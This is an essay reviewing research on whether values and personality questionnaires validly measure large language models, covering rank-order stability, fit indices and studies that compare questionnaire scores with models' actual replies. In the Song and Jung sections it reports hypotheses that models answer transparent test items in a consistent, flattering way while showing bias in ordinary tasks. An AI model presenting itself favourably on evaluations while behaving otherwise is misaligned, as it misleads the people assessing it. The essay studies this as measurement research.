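We cannot compare these figures directly with those of the 2024 study, because the Flowers Team changed the method. They created a new set of 50 personas and added longer contexts made from Reddit posts. In the study, all the personas had the same conversation topic at once, so a topic that raised everyone's benevolence equally didn't change their order. On the leaderboard, each persona usually gets a different topic, which can change it. For chess and grammar, everyone still gets the same topic, but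 the model talks to another persona instead of an ordinary user.

The new test appears to be harder, since Mixtral-Instruct, the best model of the 2024 study, scores only 0.28 on it. The leading models score about 0.81 on the same test, so the improvement is real and large. Low rank-order stability was a weakness of the models of 2023 and early 2024, not a permanent feature of LLMs. Size helps, but other factors matter too, since the small Qwen3-4B does almost as well as the much larger Qwen3-235B.

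The newest models on the leaderboard date from about spring 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may well be steadier still, but none of them are on it.

### Stable scores that may not measure values

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. A model might rank Galadriel above Sauron on benevolence in every context only because it classes her as good and him as evil, without distinguishing their values any further. Kovač and colleagues plotted Mixtral-Instruct's value scores for the Tolkien characters and found the good characters on one side, the evil ones on the other and the more complex ones in between. They reasonably took this as a sign that the scores made sense, but a crude division into good and evil could produce a similar plot.

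The leaderboard's validity measures test for more detailed structure. If Schwartz's circle is right, people who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and to give less weight to those on the opposite side. The Flowers Team check whether the simulated personas' answers follow this pattern by placing the 40 questions on a flat map, with questions that get similar answers close together. Stress, the measure of misfit, is 0 for a perfect map, 0.1 for a fair one and 0.2 for a poor one. The best score on the leaderboard is 0.151.

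The other test is confirmatory factor analysis. The researchers write down which questions should go together according to the theory, for example that all the portraits about tradition reflect one underlying value, and calculate how well this model reproduces the actual correlations between answers. They do this separately for each of the four groups of values. The comparative fit index (CFI) then compares the theory's model with a simpler baseline, usually one in which the questions are unrelated:

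CFI = 1 − (misfit of the theory's model) / (misfit of the baseline).

A CFI of 1 means that the theory accounts for the correlations about as well as it could, and researchers usually consider values above 0.90 acceptable. No model on the leaderboard scores that high. Qwen2.5-VL-72B comes closest, at 0.845, and also misses the thresholds for the two other measures of fit.

The gap may exist because the models still have room for improvement, or because a theory of human values doesn't fully apply to LLMs. Scores in the Qwen2.5-VL family support the first explanation, rising from 0.365 for the version with 3 billion parameters to 0.453 for 7 billion and 0.845 for 72 billion. The second explanation is plausible because Schwartz's circle describes which motives go together in people, and a model that learned from text need not organise its answers in the same way. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human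 Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues more generally that human tests can lose their validity outside the population they were designed for. The leaderboard also gives the second explanation some support, because most of the large models score between about 0.67 and 0.78, including the newer and bigger Qwen3-235B.

The small sample may also explain the gap. Fifty personas are few for a factor analysis, and small samples tend to make even a correct model look like a poor fit. The leaderboard shows no results for a human group of the same size. Testing one would be cheap, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the gap is related to LLMs.

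Kovač's alternative also depends on the instruments he criticises. The leaderboard varies the persona and the conversation, but it always uses a questionnaire to measure values. Kovač himself says that the format of a question brings a perspective with it, so a model could be very stable on the leaderboard and express other values when it writes an essay or negotiates a price. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the conditions under which questionnaires can be applied to LLMs remain "largely open". The donation, stealing and religion tasks relied less on self-description, but the leaderboard leaves them out.

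## Do other researchers' findings support the objection?

Other research groups have tested whether questionnaire scores predict a model's other behavior, mostly without referring to Kovač's argument. Their results support his conclusion better than they support his explanation for it.

### Questionnaire answers and replies to users

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the values that eight open models express on questionnaires with the values in the replies the models are likely to give users. They cite Kovač's 2024 study only as an example of questionnaire use, so their result is independent of his.

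The replies came from *Value Portrait* (2025), a dataset of 104 real queries, including messages to chatbots and letters to an advice column, with five possible replies to each. A group of 681 people filled in short questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as an expression of benevolence if people who cared more about benevolence identified more with it (a correlation of at least 0.30).

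Song and colleagues then looked up the probability that each model assigns to each reply. A model's score for a value v is

score(v) = (1/n) Σ (average of log P(r | q)),

where the average covers the replies r to query q that express v, and the sum covers the n queries with at least one such reply. This yields a value profile without asking the model to describe itself. The researchers did the same for the Big Five traits and compared the resulting rankings with those from two values questionnaires and two personality questionnaires:

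| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PVQ, 40 items, with PVQ, 21 items | 0.74 |
| Replies with PVQ, 40 items | 0.31 |
| Replies with PVQ, 21 items | 0.28 |
| Big Five, 44 items, with Big Five, 10 items | 0.77 |
| Replies with Big Five, 44 items | 0.26 |
| Replies with Big Five, 10 items | 0.11 |

On average, the questionnaires' results match each other far more closely than they match the replies, but models differ widely. The correlation between replies and the 40-item PVQ was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

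Song and colleagues suspect that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, which lets a model answer consistently and in a flattering way. To test this, they rewrote the items, changing "is talkative", for example, to a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. Answers to items about the same personality trait then became much less alike, and the share of variance explained by the trait fell from 0.49 to 0.24. For the PVQ, it fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, so the evidence for their explanation is weaker for values than for personality.

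They also gave seven models demographic personas, such as a young or a right-wing person. On the 40-item PVQ, the scores moved in roughly the direction that the European Social Survey shows for such people, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the replies, the similarity was −0.03. A persona that shifts questionnaire scores roughly as expected may therefore have little of the expected effect on how a model answers users. This is a problem for Kovač's leaderboard as well as for the studies he criticises.

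The reply measure scores fixed texts that a model might never write, and it is imprecise even for people. The value labels explained 8.4% of the variance in human ratings of the replies, against 2.3% expected by chance. This imprecision probably explains some of the gap. But the reply scores aren't just noise, because instruction tuning changed them in similar ways across four pairs of models. Those changes were almost unrelated to the changes in the same models' PVQ scores.

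### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. For a test closer to ordinary use, they also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The paper does not cite Kovač.

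The questionnaires were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one.

The scores also correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted the written tasks well. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

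The negative correlations are not strong evidence that questionnaire scores predict the opposite behavior. Only 16 models completed the tasks, and in a sample that small, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. Counting stereotyped words is also a rough measure of sexism, since a letter can call a woman warm without showing the hostility that part of the questionnaire asks about. The lack of a strong positive correlation in any of three such different subjects is harder to dismiss. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

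### Why a stable score can still mislead

These failures differ from the shifts that Kovač found. Suppose a model gets the same low sexism score after every conversation and in every format, but writes letters that praise men as leaders and women as warm. The questionnaire has poor validity because the stable score doesn't predict the letters. Now suppose another model's benevolence score rises and falls with the topic, and its advice becomes kinder or harsher to match. The questionnaire is valid in each context, but a score from one context does little to predict the score in another.

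Testing in more contexts helps only with the second model's problem, because it shows how much the score varies. For the first model, averaging more invalid scores would make the result more precise but not valid.

The problems are easy to confuse because Kovač uses "context" so broadly that moving from a questionnaire to a reference letter counts as a change of context. With that broad meaning, he would expect Song's and Jung's results, but they don't show that a model is a superposition of perspectives. A model with one fixed character would produce much the same results if it tended to give answers that made it look good on tests.

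Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, found evidence closer to Kovač's own, again without citing him. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the 40-item PVQ and on 1,613 scenarios in which two values conflict. Each model answered every question ten times and then wrote freely about the same material ten times.

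| Model | PVQ answers that changed | Scenario actions that changed | PVQ items with a consistent written stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% |

Mistral-7B never changed a PVQ answer when the same prompt was repeated. This was also true of each altered prompt, but the model's agreement with its original answers fell to 20.5% after minor changes. Asking it the same question ten times would therefore have made its answers seem more stable than they were, which is the mistake Kovač warns about. Mistral-7B was the least consistent of the four models when they wrote freely about the PVQ items, but the most consistent when they wrote about the scenarios, keeping the same stance on about 58% of them.

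A move of one step on the six-point scale presumably counts as a flip, so GLM4-9B's 100% flip rate does not mean that its whole profile changed. Du and colleagues also had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's choice, and Llama-3-8B gave way after one round in 91.9% of the scenario cases. The model did not hold firmly to its choices, but an argument against a choice is relevant context.

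*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) cites work by Jared Moore and colleagues, who found that larger models gave relatively consistent answers when questions were paraphrased or translated, though less so on controversial topics.

### Leanings that survive a change of persona or language

The best-known evidence against the objection comes from Lee, Lee and Cho's *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays* (2024), which cites both of Kovač's papers and addresses the dispute over whether questionnaires suit LLMs. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, a 57-item version of the PVQ and a questionnaire on moral values. Each model answered every question while playing each of 200 random personas, who differed in age, religion, income, occupation and country.

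The answers still leaned heavily towards certain options. All seven models gave more weight to avoiding harm and ensuring fairness than to loyalty, authority or purity. In at least 90% of role-plays, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. When Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with two more sets of 200 personas, the average scores hardly changed. They call this persistence "inertia", and the published version is titled *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2026).

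The agreement between persona sets is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose individual personas' scores for power vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The standard error of an average over 200 personas is 1.2/√200, or about 0.08, so two sets would have very similar averages even if the personas within each set disagreed. Lee and colleagues reject this explanation because each persona pushes the model in a different direction. But they drew the personas at random from the same list of attributes, so the averages of large sets should still be close, just as large opinion polls of the same population give similar results.

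The lean towards particular answers is more informative, because random sampling does not guarantee it. Its size is hard to judge because Lee and colleagues did not make a human comparison, and people from 100 countries might also largely agree about hurting defenceless animals.

These findings are compatible with the claim that a model's answers in one context poorly predict its answers in another. Lee and colleagues averaged results over personas, always used a multiple-choice format, and did not vary the preceding conversation. Their result is, however, evidence against the stronger view that a model has no general profile. It also fits Kovač's observation that Mixtral's characters drifted back towards the model's neutral profile in long conversations.

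*LLMs and Cultural Values* found a similar default across languages. It cites Kovač's "unexpected perspective shift" as a known difficulty with surveys of this kind. The researchers asked ten models, in 11 languages, 63 questions from Hofstede's module and the World Values Survey, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective, and collected 332,640 responses.

Both the language and the instruction changed the answers. Naming a culture in English brought them closer to those of people from that country than switching to its language did, and doing both worked no better. But the answers remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. All ten models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. Part of the bias may therefore come from a tendency to give middling answers, which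 would place a model nearest to countries with moderate averages. Whatever its cause, the bias persisted in models whose answers also changed with context.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar result. It surveyed 106 models and describes a "crystallized value core" in the advanced ones, which tended to return to their biases despite corrective instructions. It concludes that a model's expressed values depend jointly on its parameters, prompt and reasoning. By contrast, Tang, Pan and colleagues, in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, designed six kinds of prompt to change models' values and concluded that value rankings are not stable. Both conclusions can hold if models have default values that only some prompts can override. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* offers some support for this, finding that values instilled by training and values requested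 in a prompt work in partly overlapping ways inside the models.

### A defence of personality tests

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, argue that personality tests can be reliable and valid for some LLMs. The paper first appeared in July 2023, the same month as Kovač's first preprint, and was not a reply to it.

The researchers gave 18 models a 300-item personality inventory, a 44-item one, and 11 tests of related characteristics. Each model answered under 1,250 combinations of instructions, answer formats and short biographies that included details such as a favourite holiday or an interest in remodelling homes. The researchers checked whether items on the same trait agreed, whether the two inventories gave matching results, and whether the scores correlated with those on the other tests as they do in people. According to Jung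 and colleagues, 8 of the 18 models did well. Larger models and those with instruction tuning generally performed better.

This result is compatible with Kovač's critique because the method relies on the variation he describes. If a model gave identical answers under all 1,250 prompts, there would be no differences to correlate. In the study, a biography that makes a model more extraverted on one test also tends to do so on another. That is evidence of an orderly profile within each context, but we can't use it to predict how extraverted the model will be when the biography changes.

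Serapio-García and colleagues also tested behaviour. They used adjectives to instruct models to express a trait at nine levels, and found that the trait also showed in social media posts the models wrote. This answers part of the validity problem, since the tests could detect a personality the researchers had induced. It does not show that testing an uninstructed model predicts its ordinary replies, and Song and colleagues found little agreement between the two.

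### Attempts to repair the method

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2025), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues credit Kovač's 2023 paper with challenging the idea of an LLM as an individual, and they say in their 2024 preprint that they build on his paper. Since context changes the values a model expresses, they look for contexts that produce a coherent set.

They gave six models all 57 items of the PVQ in a single session, 300 times for each of five prompts. With the plain instructions, the results were poor. GPT-4 ranked following rules first among 19 values and caring for close others 18th, whereas people rank following rules 16th and caring for close others first. The most successful alternative prompt, which they call Value Anchoring, added a sentence telling the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as protecting nature from pollution.

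Under this prompt, the relations between values closely matched Schwartz's circle, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the human pattern. Rozen and colleagues found that a model scored the anchored value highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower and the opposite values lowest. Anchoring on each of the 19 values in turn therefore reproduced the whole circle.

The prompt named only one value, so the models must have learned from their training which others go with it. This finding is useful to social scientists who want to simulate people with different priorities. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) confirms it with other models and finds a closer match when the simulated population has a realistic mix of values. But the researcher chooses which value each persona holds, so the method can't show which values a model expresses by default. It deliberately uses context-dependence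 and does not solve the original measurement problem.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, examined what existing questionnaires measure. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, emotion and well-being, and looked for patterns in how the models differed. A single component, which they named the "Pinocchio dimension", accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores.

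The component seems to combine two tendencies. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Even closely related models could score far apart, with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.34. Two models might therefore get different empathy scores mainly because one more readily claims to have feelings. This interpretation is only partial, because human ratings of the items, including how much they concerned inner life and how desirable they sounded, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component.

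A tester could try to remove this effect by asking every model to answer as a typical human. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave this instruction, the models disagreed less on many items about inner experience. But the answers then describe what a model expects of people rather than its own tendencies. It is also unclear how far the problem extends to the PVQ. The component was most closely tied to questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and emotional control, whereas the PVQ's portraits mainly describe what a person considers important.
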